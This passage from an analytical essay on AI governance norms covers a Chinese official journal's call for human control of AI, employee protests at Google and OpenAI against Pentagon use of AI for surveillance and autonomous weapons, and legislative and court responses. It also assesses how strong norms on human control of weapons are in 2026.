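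Qing Yuan argues for keeping AI under human control at all times and for red lines that nobody may cross, but does not specify the lines. The essay recommends long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons. It proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and letting each country choose how to govern AI. The essay does not bind China, which abstained on autonomous weapons in both 2024 and 2025 and did not join the A Coruña declaration.

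The essay also accuses "certain countries" of stretching national security to cover AI and of using export controls to split the industry. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde make a similar complaint about securitisation in general. The accusation also suits China, which American export controls were meant to hold back. Even so, an official journal trying to rally readers for a race would have had little reason to warn that the technology might kill everyone. Burnham and *Qiushi* both treat loss of control as a threat to survival, and both use it to argue for restraint. Neither text discusses whether either government would accept an inspector in its own laboratories.

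### Protest inside the AI companies

In the United States, the most visible resistance came from people who build the models. As Anthropic's deadline approached in February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees published the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight".

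The letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder counted about 225 at first, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same two limits on Gemini. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

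Some employees of rival companies went further than signing a letter to their own employers and filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

The letter's signatories do seem to hold the norm. They objected to particular uses and asked their own companies to give up business, which sympathy for a competitor does not require. Solidarity with a company that the government had treated badly and dislike of the Trump administration probably also played a part.

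Google made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that an open letter against military use of the company's AI had about a thousand signatures and was the only organised pushback so far. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract that Google then let lapse. Fewer employees may object to such work now, or objecting may have become harder because, according to a person Fortune interviewed, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven.

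OpenAI's staff and critics appear to have achieved more. The company amended the surveillance clause in its Pentagon agreement three days after announcing the deal, very likely because of the heavy criticism it faced. It did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, although the protesters had objected to both uses.

### Courts, Congress and voters

Protest changes what a government does only if someone with authority acts on it, and in Anthropic's case two courts had that authority. One ruled for the company and the other upheld its exclusion from military systems, but neither decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for the two purposes in dispute. A complete victory for Anthropic would protect a supplier that refuses those uses, but another supplier could still agree to them.

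A statute would apply to all of them. The Senate committee's draft defence bill and several rival bills would set limits by law, but a committee's approval has no legal force. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the House version is much weaker. Trump could also veto a bill, and his June order shows that he prefers limits the executive branch writes for itself.

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027, and any bill the old Congress has not passed by then lapses. Supporters of the two limits would have to reintroduce their bills.

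Before the election, Quinnipiac found that most respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. That preference is easy to express, and it does not show how many people would change their vote over the issue. The wide support for human control of AI in the AP-NORC poll is also general. Someone could want humans to control AI and still be happy for the army to use a drone that picks its own targets, or for an agency to buy location data. Based on these polls, politicians who supported the two limits would probably find a receptive public, although the polls don't show that the public has asked for those limits.

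### Four measures of the norm's strength

Schmidt and Sikkink designed their four measures for the torture ban, but the measures also fit the expectation that humans should control weapons that use AI. This expectation does well on concordance, which is acceptance of the norm as legitimate. Every year, more than 90% of the countries voting at the UN have supported work towards rules. That is far above the one third at which Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms tend to spread, but voting for talks is much easier than accepting a ban. The countries holding back also matter a great deal, because many of those that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States has since joined the opponents.

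Third-party reactions have been public but mild. Guterres and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to agree on a treaty, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States by name when the Geneva conference failed to produce one. After 9/11, Dutch worries about prisoners delayed a troop deployment to Afghanistan, but no country is known to have faced a comparable penalty for blocking rules on autonomous weapons.

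Compliance is the hardest to judge. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflict zones, but not yet on a large scale. Outside observers can't easily tell whether a drone or its operator chose the target. Even a government that wanted to comply would have trouble showing that it had, since "appropriate" human judgment can mean almost anything.

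AI safety norms are weakest in their implementation. The torture ban gained courts, inspectors and criminal convictions after 2001, whereas there is no treaty on AI in weapons, and the A Coruña principles have no inspectors. California and the EU now enforce promises about dangerous capabilities, but their laws do not limit how armies use AI models.

This looks more like an emerging norm that has stalled than an established one in decline. Most governments want a rule, and a few powerful ones are keeping it from becoming law. The United States has regressed in a narrower sense, because it endorsed the REAIM document in 2024 and then refused to endorse the next one. Other countries have mostly not followed it.

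### Does an outcry show that a norm is alive?

Defenders of the AI norms can argue that the protests of 2026 show the norms still have force. Finnemore and Sikkink treat criticism and justification as signs that a norm exists, and both were plentiful. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI published red lines within a day of its rival's punishment. On this view, neither would have done so if the norms no longer mattered.

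Protest shows that a norm exists, but not how strong it is. People protest when someone breaks or threatens a norm they hold, so they may be silent when a norm is secure or already dead, and protest loudly while it is declining. The torture ban had many defenders in 2004, after the Abu Ghraib photographs, but the CIA continued its interrogation programme for three more years.

Critics reply that the consequences of breaking a norm are what protect it. Schmidt and Sikkink's finding that fear of prosecution helped protect the torture ban supports this view. In 2018 Google risked resignations and bad press if it kept the Maven contract, and mainly lost money by giving it up. By March 2026 a developer that refused the Pentagon's terms could also expect an official finding that it endangered national security. To protect the norm then, a thousand signatures would have had to worry Google's managers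 more than the prospect of losing money and facing such a finding.

An outcry can achieve something without formal penalties, so the critics go too far if they mean otherwise. Angry users, employees and reporters pushed OpenAI to amend its contract when no court order or statute required it, and the company accepted a limit that seems stricter than the law. But the limit lasts only as long as the contract, and the protesters will probably never see how the Pentagon interprets it.
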